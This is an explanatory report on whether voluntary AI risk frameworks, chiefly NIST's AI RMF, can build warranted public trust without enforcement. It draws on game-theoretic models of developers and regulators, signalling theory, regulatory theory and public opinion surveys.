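# Voluntary and Mandatory AI Risk Frameworks: Can Standards Alone Build Trust in AI?

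## What voluntary AI risk frameworks are and what they claim about trust

An AI risk framework is a published guide to finding, measuring and reducing the harm that an AI system might cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database of ways to reduce AI risk, draws on 47 such guides. A framework is voluntary when no law requires organisations to follow it. The best-known voluntary framework is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Department of Commerce agency that develops standards and measurement methods.

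NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) states on its first page that understanding and managing the risks of AI will help to "enhance trustworthiness, and in turn, cultivate public trust". This makes two claims, first that organisations that manage risk in the way NIST describes will end up with better systems, and second that the public will trust systems more when they deserve more trust. Either could be true without the other. A company might make its software much safer without anybody outside noticing, or win the public over with advertising without improving the software. The first claim therefore needs evidence from tests and incident records, and the second needs evidence from surveys and experiments.

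NIST did not offer either kind in 2023. In a short chapter on effectiveness, it wrote that its future work would include evaluations and ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness. The same chapter lists nine benefits that users can expect, such as clearer documentation and better information sharing, but does not include public trust.

### Where the AI RMF came from

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The act gave NIST two years to work with companies and other public bodies on a "voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 278h–1*, required methods for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks, along with case studies and common definitions of properties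 such as safety, privacy, fairness and explainability. It barred NIST from prescribing particular products and gave it no power to inspect organisations, fine them or order them to change anything. The provision does not mention public trust; NIST added the promise that trustworthy systems would lead to it.

NIST drafted the document with public input. It issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and then on two drafts, released in March and August 2022. When it released the final version on 26 January 2023, NIST said the work had taken 18 months and drawn about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations.

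NIST's concept paper for the AI RMF, which was open for comment until 25 January 2022, proposed a framework with a Core, Profiles and "Tiers". Version 1.0 has a Core, which sets out the work to do, and Profiles, which adapt it to a particular setting, but no Tiers. In NIST's older cybersecurity framework, tiers describe how rigorous an organisation's risk management is. Without them, an organisation that says it uses the AI RMF has no agreed scale for stating how thoroughly it does so.

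### Present status

Version 1.0 remains the current text, but NIST is revising it. NIST had planned a review with formal public input by 2028, but in July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction is in the *2025 AI Action Plan*, available from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The clearest target in version 1.0 is a category on workforce diversity and inclusion. An item on the environmental impact of training AI models might count as a reference to climate change. In August 2026 the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* still opened with a notice that a revision was in progress, and the notice gave no date.

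The episode matters for the argument about trust because it shows that an administration can have parts of a voluntary framework rewritten without a vote in Congress. But the 2020 Act limits this power, because it names fairness and bias among the properties that NIST must define, and an instruction from the White House does not repeal that requirement.

NIST has kept adding to the framework. Its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

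Newer US documents may also call the technology "super intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that the order covers the same systems as before and leaves the legal definitions unchanged. NIST's topic page is headed *Super intelligence*, in line with the order, but the framework listed below the heading keeps its old name.

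### What NIST counts as trustworthy

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It describes trustworthy AI through seven characteristics. To illustrate these, suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that marks possible lung cancers on chest X-rays.

- **Valid and reliable:** the tool finds cancers in the use for which the hospital bought it, and goes on doing so over time.
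- **Safe:** under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient:** it withstands attacks and unexpected events, and recovers or fails gracefully when it cannot.
- **Accountable and transparent:** people who deal with the tool can get information about it and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results.
- **Explainable and interpretable:** staff can learn how the tool reached an output and what the output means for the patient in front of them.
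- **Privacy-enhanced:** its design protects patients' identities and their control over information about them.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** the hospital has looked for bias, whether in the data, in the calculations or in the people who use them, and has dealt with what it found.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". The characteristics can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy may make a tool less accurate when data are scarce, and a more accurate tool may be harder to interpret. NIST does not say how to settle such conflicts and leaves them, along with the choice of measures and thresholds, to human judgement in each case.

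### One hospital, four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* sets out the practical part of the framework in full. It has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. The hospital example is invented but follows NIST's steps.

Govern concerns the hospital itself. Its managers write a policy, make senior executives responsible for risk decisions, list the AI systems already in use, train staff and plan for failures in suppliers' products. They also set the hospital's risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will accept to get what it wants from the tool. NIST does not prescribe a level, so one hospital might require that the tool miss no more than 3 cancers in 100 while another accepts 10, and both would be following the framework.

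Under Map, the hospital describes what the tool is for, which patients it will serve, who will read its output and what it cannot do. Staff estimate the likelihood and severity of each kind of harm, such as a missed cancer, a needless biopsy, or a radiologist looking less carefully because the tool is usually right. Much of the information has to come from the vendor, and NIST warns that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk. The hospital decides how much the assessment covers, such as whether to include emergency patients X-rayed on portable machines, and which outsiders to consult. It then makes a first decision on whether to proceed.

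Measure is the testing stage. NIST wants the tool tested in conditions similar to those in which it will be used, so a vendor's results from very different hospitals would be a weak substitute for a local trial. The hospital chooses the metrics, starting with those for the most serious risks. It also chooses the assessors, who may be independent outsiders or staff who did not build the system. If it cannot measure a risk, or decides not to, it should document that. NIST acknowledges elsewhere in the framework that people can oversimplify measurements or game them.

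In Manage, the hospital uses these results to decide whether to deploy the tool and whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each important risk. After deployment, it should monitor the tool, keep a way to switch it off, let people appeal or override its outputs, and tell those affected about errors. NIST says development and deployment should stop when a system presents unacceptable risk, such as when severe harm is already occurring, but the hospital judges whether that point has come.

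A hospital that did all of this would know far more about its tool than one that relied on the sales brochure. This is the best reason to expect the practices can make systems more trustworthy. But NIST lets users choose among the categories and subcategories according to their resources. Two hospitals can both truthfully say they use the AI RMF even if one has tested the tool on its own patients and the other has only written a policy and named a committee, so a patient can't tell from that statement alone which hospital tested its tool.

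A real hospital would have other reasons to be careful, including medical-device law, privacy law and the prospect of being sued. NIST tells users to follow the laws that apply to them, and does not claim that its own document has the same force. It writes that risk management needs accountability and incentives inside the organisation, and that using the AI RMF alone "will not lead to these changes or provide the appropriate ...".

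### From free choice to legal duty

If the incentives have to come from elsewhere, it matters how much pressure there is to follow a given document. "Voluntary" and "mandatory" are two ends of a scale, and much of AI governance lies between them.

| Instrument | What holds the organisation to it | What happens if it stops complying | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Its own choice | Nothing | The AI RMF |
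| Public pledge | A promise it has announced | Criticism, and perhaps lost business | A company's public commitment to use the AI RMF |
| Certifiable standard | An outside auditor, whom it usually pays | It can lose the certificate, and customers who insist on one | ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation |
| Standard backed by a safe harbour | A legal advantage for those who follow it | It loses the advantage, but has not broken the law merely by stopping | A law that gives followers of a named standard a defence in court |
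| Binding rule | A statute or regulation | A penalty, an order or liability | The European Union's AI Act |

A document's position on this scale depends on both its wording and how others use it. The AI RMF moved up a step on the day it came out, when NIST released statements from organisations that had committed to using or promoting it. A hospital could move it further up by writing it into a purchasing contract, which would require the vendor to follow recommendations that remain voluntary for everyone else.

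A House bill of May 2026 would also bring the AI RMF closer to a duty for federal agencies, without changing its status for private companies. Under the text published by FedScoop (2026), NIST would provide agencies with standards and guidelines consistent with the framework, and with tools for using it when they develop, buy and run AI systems.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI (OCC, 2026). It covers matters such as testing, data, outside suppliers and internal audit. This adds another kind of pressure, because banks know that an examiner may ask about each of these, whereas a hospital can't expect such questions from NIST.

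### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an AI system or its maker when a failure could harm that person. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make such reliance reasonable, which a system or its maker can have or lack regardless of what anyone believes about them. Trust is warranted when it rests on evidence of trustworthiness.

Patients' trust in a hospital's AI can rise without the AI becoming more trustworthy. Suppose the hospital's X-ray tool misses 8 cancers in every 100. The hospital puts up posters saying that it manages AI under a national framework, and the share of patients who are happy to have the tool read their scans rises from half to two-thirds. The added trust is unwarranted because the tool still misses 8 in 100.

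Suppose instead that the hospital tests the tool properly, finds that it does badly on images from portable machines, and stops using it for those patients. Missed cancers fall to 5 in 100 of the cases it still reads. The local newspaper reports that the hospital has found a fault in its AI, and patients trust the tool less even though it is now more trustworthy.

Patients can reasonably trust a doctor's licence without reading the doctor's exam papers, as long as the licensing body checks candidates and rejects some. Similarly, statements about AI support warranted trust to the extent that, if they were false, they would not be made or would be found out.

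NIST recognizes part of this problem. It cautions that people may assume AI systems work well in every setting and may see them as more objective than humans, whether or not they are. Where people make these assumptions, good risk management should lower trust in some systems. NIST also notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. Yet it writes in the same passage that transparency increases confidence, and in discussing explainability, it assumes that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output. Sometimes people perceive risk because the risk is real, and an explanation that reassured them would then raise their trust without justification.

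According to NIST, its director, Laurie Locascio, described trust in January 2023 as necessary for society to accept AI widely. But people also use things they do not trust, so adoption figures are poor evidence of trust, and poorer evidence of warranted trust. A patient whose only nearby hospital has installed the tool, for example, will probably have the scan anyway and would count as a success in those figures.

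### Three positions

There are three views of what voluntary frameworks can achieve. The first is that standards suffice. Its supporters argue that organisations already have reasons to manage risk well, since failures lose them customers and damage their reputation, but need a good method, which experts can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. If so, systems should improve and public trust should rise where organisations adopt a framework, without legal compulsion. The second view is that standards need law behind them. The method may be sound, but careless organisations will skip the expensive parts unless somebody checks and can impose consequences, and the public has little reason to believe unchecked promises. People who hold this view would expect most of the improvement, and most of the warranted trust, where audits, penalties or liability accompany the standard. The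 third and most critical view is that standards delay law. Companies and legislators can cite a voluntary framework as proof that the matter is in hand, so binding rules arrive later or in a weaker form, while the public feels safer than it is. Supporters of the last two views both want law, but they disagree about whether publishing a voluntary framework first brings it closer.

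## Theory: why standards without enforcement might or might not earn trust

Whether a voluntary framework can earn warranted trust depends partly on incentives, which theorists can study without waiting for surveys or company audits. Most of the arguments predate AI and come from economics and research on how governments regulate business.

### The case for voluntary standards

Much of the case comes from business groups and from people who follow standards closely. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses worldwide, makes the argument about speed in its policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025). Standards bodies regularly review their published standards and can revise or withdraw them as technology changes, without waiting for a legislature. The paper concedes that standard-setting is often slow compared with the pace of AI. NIST's record fits both points,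 since it added a generative AI profile within 18 months of releasing the AI RMF but has yet to revise the main text.

Standards also draw on what companies know. Rhode (2024), in *The surprising role of voluntary standards in AI regulation*, argues that standards bodies already bring together people who understand how to build and deploy the technology, and adds that Britain's national standards body has a consumer network on its committees. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) makes the related point that companies that help write rules have less reason to fight them. But these companies may also want lenient rules. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, warns that legislators are handing decisions to technical bodies that are relatively opaque and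 sometimes captured by industry.

National laws generally apply only within a country's borders, but AI supply chains cross them. Rhode imagines a model from a Chinese laboratory that runs on American hardware and learns from data labelled around the world. No single legislature governs all of this, but companies in each country can agree to test the model in the same way. This works only if they agree on one standard, and the International Chamber of Commerce worries that the standards being prepared for the EU AI Act will differ slightly from the international ones.

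Legislating too early also carries risks. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a double bind in which nobody can predict a new technology's effects until people use it, when it may be too late to control. Early rules may stop useful work or miss the real danger. Voluntary practice can provide experience in the meantime. *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* (Gupta, 2024) gives the example of model cards, documents in which developers describe how they trained and tested a model. Companies adopted them voluntarily, and the EU AI Act later encouraged some developers to use them. Gupta and the Federation of American Scientists still want enforceable standards in the long run, so this argument supports voluntary frameworks as a temporary stage.

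### The case against

Safety precautions take money and time, which competitors can save by skipping them. Han and colleagues model this as a race between two companies to dominate a market with AI. At each step, a company either takes safety precautions, which cost 1, or skips them and moves 50% faster. The companies share revenue of 4 per step in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A company that skips precautions risks losing everything it has gained in a disaster.

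If that risk is 50%, the model's formulas give two careful companies an average return of 51 each per step and two careless ones 38.5 each, so both would be better off if both were careful. But a careless company racing against a careful one earns about 76, while its careful rival earns less than 1. Each company therefore does better by being careless, whatever the other does, and publishing a voluntary standard doesn't change these returns.

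The result depends on how much carelessness hurts the careless company. At a 90% risk of disaster, a company facing a careful rival earns 51 by being careful and only about 15 by cutting corners, so neither has a reason to abandon a standard that both follow. People who say companies already have good reasons to manage risk have this situation in mind. However, the model includes only the company's own losses from a disaster. If the disaster also injures patients or bystanders, a company can find a risk worth taking when the public would not. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, conclude that nobody should expect even relatively safety-minded AI companies to strike the best balance under this kind of competition.

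The other main objection is that outsiders can't tell whether an organisation has kept its promises. Schiff distinguishes standards that ask an organisation to follow a procedure, such as assessing impacts, from standards that set a result its system must achieve. The AI RMF is procedural. It is easier to verify that a company has held a meeting or written a document than that its system is fair, but the meeting or document can be superficial. Gupta notes that developers also choose what to disclose. Meta described the training data in the model card for its first LLaMA model but left it out for Llama 2. A careless firm can thus benefit from a scheme's reputation without doing the work, a form of free riding that researchers have measured in other industries.

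### When a claim of compliance is informative

Economists study this problem with signalling models, in which people show a hidden quality by doing something that would cost more for those who lack it. Suppose a firm gains a benefit B, such as extra sales, by claiming to follow a standard. The claim is informative only if B is more than the claim costs a careful firm but less than it costs a careless one. No firm makes the claim if B is below both costs, and every firm makes it if B is above both, so in either case customers can't use it to tell careful firms from careless ones.

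Without enforcement the two costs are almost the same, because a careless firm can put the same sentence on its website. An audit can drive them apart. Let c be the cost of making the claim, q the probability that an audit catches a false one, and F the penalty. A careful firm gains B − c, assuming that the audit never condemns it by mistake. A careless firm also has to reckon with the expected penalty, so it makes the claim if

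B − c − qF > 0.

Take B = 100 and c = 10, so that a careful firm always gains 90. The table shows what a careless firm does.

| Chance of catching a false claim (q) | Penalty (F) | Careless firm's gain from claiming | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 100 − 10 − 10 = 80 | Claims |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 − 10 − 100 = −10 | Stays silent |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 − 10 − 50 = 40 | Claims |
| 1 | 80 | 100 − 10 − 80 = 10 | Claims |

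With a penalty of 200, the careless firm gives up the claim once q passes 0.45. With a penalty below 90, it makes the claim even if the auditor catches every lie. If a scheme's only sanction is to withdraw a certificate, and a firm that is caught loses only the benefit of its claim, then F is at most 100 and the audit has to catch more than 90% of false claims to deter them.

Firms differ in what they gain from claiming compliance, so some careless ones will claim it and others won't. Suppose 40 of 100 firms are careful and all 40 claim compliance. If 90% of the 60 careless firms do too, customers see 94 claims, of which 40 are true. A claim then raises the chance that a firm is careful only from 40% to 43%. If better audits cut the share of careless firms making the claim to 10%, customers see 46 claims, of which 40 are true, and the chance rises to 87%, although the claim looks the same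 in both cases.

Audits can also change how firms behave. Suppose a careless firm could become careful at a cost of 60. When q is 0.05 and the penalty is 200, the firm gains 80 by lying and only 30 by reforming and then making an honest claim, so it lies. When q is 0.5, it would lose 10 by lying and still gain 30 by reforming, so it reforms. Enforcement can therefore support both of NIST's claims, by making systems better and by giving the public a reason to believe that they are better.

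When an organisation says only that it uses the AI RMF, q is close to zero, and more auditors would not raise q much, because even a hospital that has only written a policy can truthfully say the same. An auditor can't catch a false claim if almost nothing would make it false, so a standard has to be specific before enforcement can help.

In signalling theory, a standard can work without a regulator if it asks for something that is much harder on careless firms than on careful ones, even when nobody imposes a penalty. Publishing a tool's error rates from an independent trial does a firm little harm if the results are good, but may lose it most of its sales if they are bad. A voluntary standard that asked for this would distinguish careful firms from careless ones better than one that asked for a policy document. Somebody would still need to notice when a firm made up its results.

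### Self-regulation under threat of law

A company may keep a voluntary promise because breaking it could lead to a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this for pollution. In the model, firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise and press for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, politicians respond to pressure from both firms and citizens and set a mandatory standard. Firms can avoid this by cleaning up just enough that citizens no longer find a campaign worth the trouble.

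Suppose a law would be worth 30 to the citizens and a campaign for it would cost them 10. They would gain 20, so the firms must offer voluntary measures worth about 20 to prevent the campaign. If the campaign would cost 25, measures worth 5 are enough. If a law is impossible, the firms need not offer anything. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups and found that firms released less when the threat grew.

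In this theory, heading off a law is not necessarily bad. Citizens who accept measures worth 20 are no worse off than if they had campaigned, and everybody saves the cost of the fight. But the theory assumes that citizens can see what the firms have done and that the firms can't easily undo it. A filter on a factory chimney comes closer to meeting both conditions than a promise to test AI models thoroughly. If the public believes a pledge is worth 20 when it is worth 5, the firms have headed off a law by giving the public much less than it thinks it got, which is what people fear when they say that standards delay law. Schiff and Gupta both think AI companies regulate themselves partly to avoid rules they would like less.

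The threat of regulation also has to be believable. The Federation of American Scientists describes a June 2026 US executive order that asks developers to submit their most capable models for government review before release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. If Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett are right, ruling out licensing weakens the companies' reason to take part in the review.

### Responsive regulation

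Ayres and Braithwaite gave voluntary compliance a larger role in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) because they saw businesses as having mixed motives. Some managers want to do the right thing, some obey only when it pays, and many do both at different times. A regulator who punishes everyone will make willing firms resentful, but if the regulator only persuades, firms that obey only when it pays will take advantage.

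Ayres and Braithwaite propose a pyramid of regulatory responses. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator explains and persuades. Above that come warnings, then fines, then criminal penalties, and at the top the loss of the firm's licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm does not cooperate, and comes back down when it does. For example, if the maker of a hospital's X-ray tool had not tested it on images from portable machines, the regulator would first tell the company what tests it expected. If the company did not run them, the regulator would issue a warning and later a fine, and could eventually take the tool off the market. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works better when the regulator can impose these sanctions, even if it rarely does.

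Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and breaking them is an offence. This keeps some advantages of voluntary standards, since the company knows its own technology and can propose changes quickly. To stop regulators from growing too close to companies, they would give public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a place in its negotiations with companies.

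Responsive regulation assumes a regulator that deals with the same firms repeatedly, can find out what they are doing, and can impose both mild and severe sanctions. NIST has only persuasion, the base of the pyramid. Under this theory, a document like the AI RMF is a sensible starting point for most firms, but firms that ignore it should face stronger measures.

### Models of users, developers and regulators

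Ayres and Braithwaite assume a regulator that is willing to do its job. Alalawi and colleagues ask what happens if regulators, like developers, can save money by cutting corners. They use evolutionary game theory, in which people copy whoever is doing better instead of working out the best strategy. In their model, users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement.

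A developer does better by complying if the penalty, multiplied by the share of users who adopt and the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds the cost of safety. If the penalty is 1.5 and safety costs 0.5, as in the paper, more than a third of regulators have to enforce even if every user adopts. But in the basic version of the model, regulators earn the same funding whether or not they enforce, so they stop enforcing. Developers then stop complying, however large the penalty, so a mandatory rule can fail in the same way as a voluntary one.

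The paper examines two remedies. One is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This helps for a while, but once developers comply, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they relax and unsafe development can return. The other is for users to adopt AI only when they can see that its regulator does a good job. This produced safe development and wide adoption when enforcement cost 0.5, compared with a benefit of 4 to each party, but failed when enforcement cost 5. Evaluating the most capable AI models is expensive, so the high-cost case may be more realistic for frontier developers.

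Alalawi and colleagues treat trust as the decision to adopt, although people also adopt systems they distrust. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by defining trust as checking less often. In its model, users deal with the same developer many times, and each check lowers their payoff. Some users always adopt, some never do, and others check and stop using a system that proves unsafe. The model has three stable outcomes: developers are unsafe and nobody adopts, developers are unsafe and people adopt anyway, or developers are safe and people adopt. The third is stable if the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety.

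The simulations in the same paper are more encouraging for voluntary schemes. They set the penalty at 0.1 and the cost of safety at 0.5, so the law alone would deter nobody, but developers still became safe when users could check at low cost. Averaged over ten rounds, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from a user who checks and leaves after the first round. Developers therefore do better by being safe if more than about 11% of adopting users check.

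Once developers build safe systems, checking wastes each user's money, so people stop. When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of what a safe system was worth to the user, the simulated population swung between safe and unsafe periods. When it cost 1, most users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. Cheap checks can therefore partly replace penalties, and a standard that made AI systems easier to compare would help. But a patient usually can't check an X-ray tool, however much they spend, and would depend on somebody else to do it.

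Media coverage might give AI developers a reason to build safely even without government enforcement. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea in a model with no government. Users can pay for careful reporting on whether a developer is safe, or follow free reports that are no more accurate than a coin toss. In the model, coverage can lead to safe development, but it fails if reports are too unreliable or if either good reporting or safety costs too much. For example, if a sale is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs 1 and every user follows the careful reports, those reports must be right more than 62.5% of the time for safety to be the more profitable choice. The paper cites a case in which the news site Vox reported on OpenAI contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising the company,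 and OpenAI then dropped them. A reporter can confirm a written clause more easily than the quality of a company's safety tests.

Han and colleagues come closest to a formal defence of voluntary commitments. They return to the race between two companies and let them promise each other to be careful. Promising is voluntary, but a company that breaks its promise suffers a penalty that slows it down. A company that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment, but careful companies see that it has not promised and drop their own precautions. This arrangement worked better than punishing all risk-taking. It produced more safety in races where companies would otherwise have been careless against their common interest, and it left them free to move fast where the danger was low. However, companies that made false promises began to appear when punishing a cheat harmed the punisher as much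 as the cheat.

In all four models, cheap information and real consequences matter, but The Anh Han is an author of each, so they are not independent confirmations. The researchers also chose the payoffs rather than measuring them in the AI industry. The models are useful for showing which assumptions an argument needs. Anyone who believes a standard will work without penalties should be able to say who will check compliance, what checking will cost them, and what a careless company will lose.

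### Can law create trust, or only reliance?

In all these models, people trust a developer because the developer would be worse off if it let them down. Some philosophers would not call that trust, because they think trust involves expecting goodwill or commitment from someone. I can rely on a shelf to hold my books and be disappointed if it breaks, but it has not betrayed me. On this view, AI systems have neither goodwill nor commitment. A company that behaves well only to avoid a fine has not shown goodwill either, so the law would only give people grounds to rely on the company.

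Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2022), in *Before and beyond trust*, accept this conclusion for AI in medicine and think policymakers should too. They argue that trust leaves patients vulnerable, and that governments should first build strong, enforceable rules that make reliance safe. Trust might then grow from a record of fixing problems. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more generous reading of the law. Under the Act, high-risk systems carry the CE mark, which shows that they conform to EU rules, and public authorities oversee the process behind it. Someone who relies on the mark is therefore relying on the people who stand behind it, not only on a machine. This argument depends on the quality of the oversight, because a mark that nobody checked would be another claim that is easy to make.

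In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC lectures, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill in effect shifted the question from how much people trust to whether their trust is warranted. She said that people need evidence they can judge for themselves in order to place trust well. She was also wary of heavy auditing, which can push professionals to serve targets instead of their patients or pupils. Her warning complicates the signalling model, in which a higher q is always better. If an audit measures the wrong thing, raising q makes firms better at passing the audit, and the public may feel more reassured while care gets worse.

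Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, apply similar concerns to the Commission's original proposal for the Act. In their reading, the proposal treated an AI system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable, and left many of those judgements to developers. They object that experts and citizens may disagree about which risks are acceptable, and that institutions have to keep demonstrating trustworthiness over time, so a single assessment before sale is not enough. They add that the law can only produce trust if the public trusts the law itself. People who have suffered discrimination from public bodies, for instance, may have good reason to doubt an official seal, so a mandatory rule could make AI more trustworthy without persuading those who have most to fear from it.

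Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating for trust*, take a position between these. They identify 16 factors that affect trust in AI and automation, and conclude that law can influence some of them much more than others. Rules about which tasks AI may perform are more likely to affect trust than measures to make people aware of their own over-reliance on machines. In the hospital, requiring a radiologist to also read every scan would probably increase trust more than training radiologists not to rely too heavily on the tool.

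## Surveys: what people say would make them trust AI

In theory, people should trust claims about AI more when somebody checks them and can penalise false ones. Pollsters have asked people in many countries whether rules and checks would reassure them, and who should be in charge. Most people say they want binding rules, but many doubt that their government would regulate AI well.

### How many people trust AI

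Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They collected about 1,000 online responses in each country between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the survey independently, with some funding from the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers randomly assigned each person to questions about one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general.

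The Melbourne team defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system. In their survey, 46% of people were at least somewhat willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Willingness was highest for AI in health care, at 52%. It was much lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%), though online samples may exaggerate this gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, notes that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. However, the differences between countries remained after the Melbourne team controlled for age and education.

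People trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety. While 65% thought AI systems gave accurate output and a helpful service, only 52% thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound. If patients see a hospital's X-ray tool the same way, a vendor who publishes its accuracy will be addressing the lesser of their concerns.

### What people say would raise their trust

In the same survey, 70% agreed that AI needs regulation and 17% disagreed. Only 43% thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate. A majority supported each of the five possible regulators listed: 76% wanted international law, 71% wanted industry, government and regulators to share the job, 69% wanted their government or existing regulators to do it, 65% wanted the industry to do it, and 64% wanted a new independent AI regulator. Respondents could agree with all five, and at least a third must have supported both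 industry regulation and law, so the 65% for industry does not mean that people prefer self-regulation to law.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked what organisations could do to make people more willing to trust an AI system.

| "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…" | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Somebody monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
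| Organisations train their staff to use it safely and responsibly | 84% |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible AI use | 84% |
| It adheres to international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures it | 74% |

We can't tell from this survey whether people would find a law more reassuring than a voluntary framework. Standards did almost as well as law, which seems to favor voluntary standards, but respondents had to imagine a system that does adhere to a standard, whereas a patient usually hears only a claim that it does. The figure for law is also hard to interpret, because that line includes "policies", which could mean a hospital's own rules.

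Independent assurance came last, although it would make several of the other promises believable. People may not have thought about how they would know whether an organisation had kept its word, or they may also distrust auditors. KPMG's funding is unlikely to explain the low ranking, since its member firms sell assurance.

Evidence that an AI tool works may not be enough to make people rely on it alone. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 US adults on 19–23 March 2026. If an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% would still want both the AI and a human to read their scans, 14% would want only a human and 3% would want only the AI. One academic who worked on the poll took this as a sign of distrust. It could also be good sense, because two readers may catch different mistakes.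 Either way, the result fits the view that requiring a radiologist to read every scan would reassure patients.

### Confidence in institutions and trust in AI

Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which beliefs best predict trust in AI. Each link has a score, and scores further from zero mean stronger links. The strongest predictor, at 0.62, was the "institutional pathway", which combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient with the belief that governments, companies and other bodies will use AI in the public interest. Expecting benefits from AI came next at 0.23, followed by knowledge and training at 0.11. Concern about risks predicted only slightly lower trust, at −0.08. The model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust.

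The researchers measured whether people believed the safeguards were adequate, so this result does not show that better laws produce trust. In the same survey, 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Since about 43% called the safeguards adequate and only 17% knew of any, at least about a quarter of respondents must have been satisfied with safeguards they had never heard of.

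It could also be that people who already like AI assume someone is overseeing it. The measures also overlap. One of the four statements about safeguards was that there are enough "to make me feel comfortable" with AI, which is close to a measure of trust itself.

Wanting regulation is different from thinking it adequate, and can be a sign of distrust. In Finland, 86% said AI needs regulation and only 25% were willing to trust AI. In India, the figures were 48% and 76%. This comparison can't show whether Finns would trust AI more if they got the rules they want.

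### Support for binding rules

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in 2024. Greenberg reports in *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI* that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, which predated ChatGPT. 65% said the same of procedures for appealing against AI decisions, and 61% of more information about how AI had contributed to a decision. This complicates NIST's view that transparency increases confidence, because although information does seem to help, more people said that laws and regulation would.

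The institute polled another 1,928 UK adults in late 2025, this time only about regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% said independent regulation of AI was important, and 1% said it was not at all important. Respondents also wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful products (89%) and wanted mandatory safety testing (82%). Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. Parker works at the institute and uses the results to argue for binding law. Some of the questions also make the cautious answer easy to choose. For example, 89% agreed that AI products should be held back until they are "proved to be safe", but few products of any kind could meet that test.

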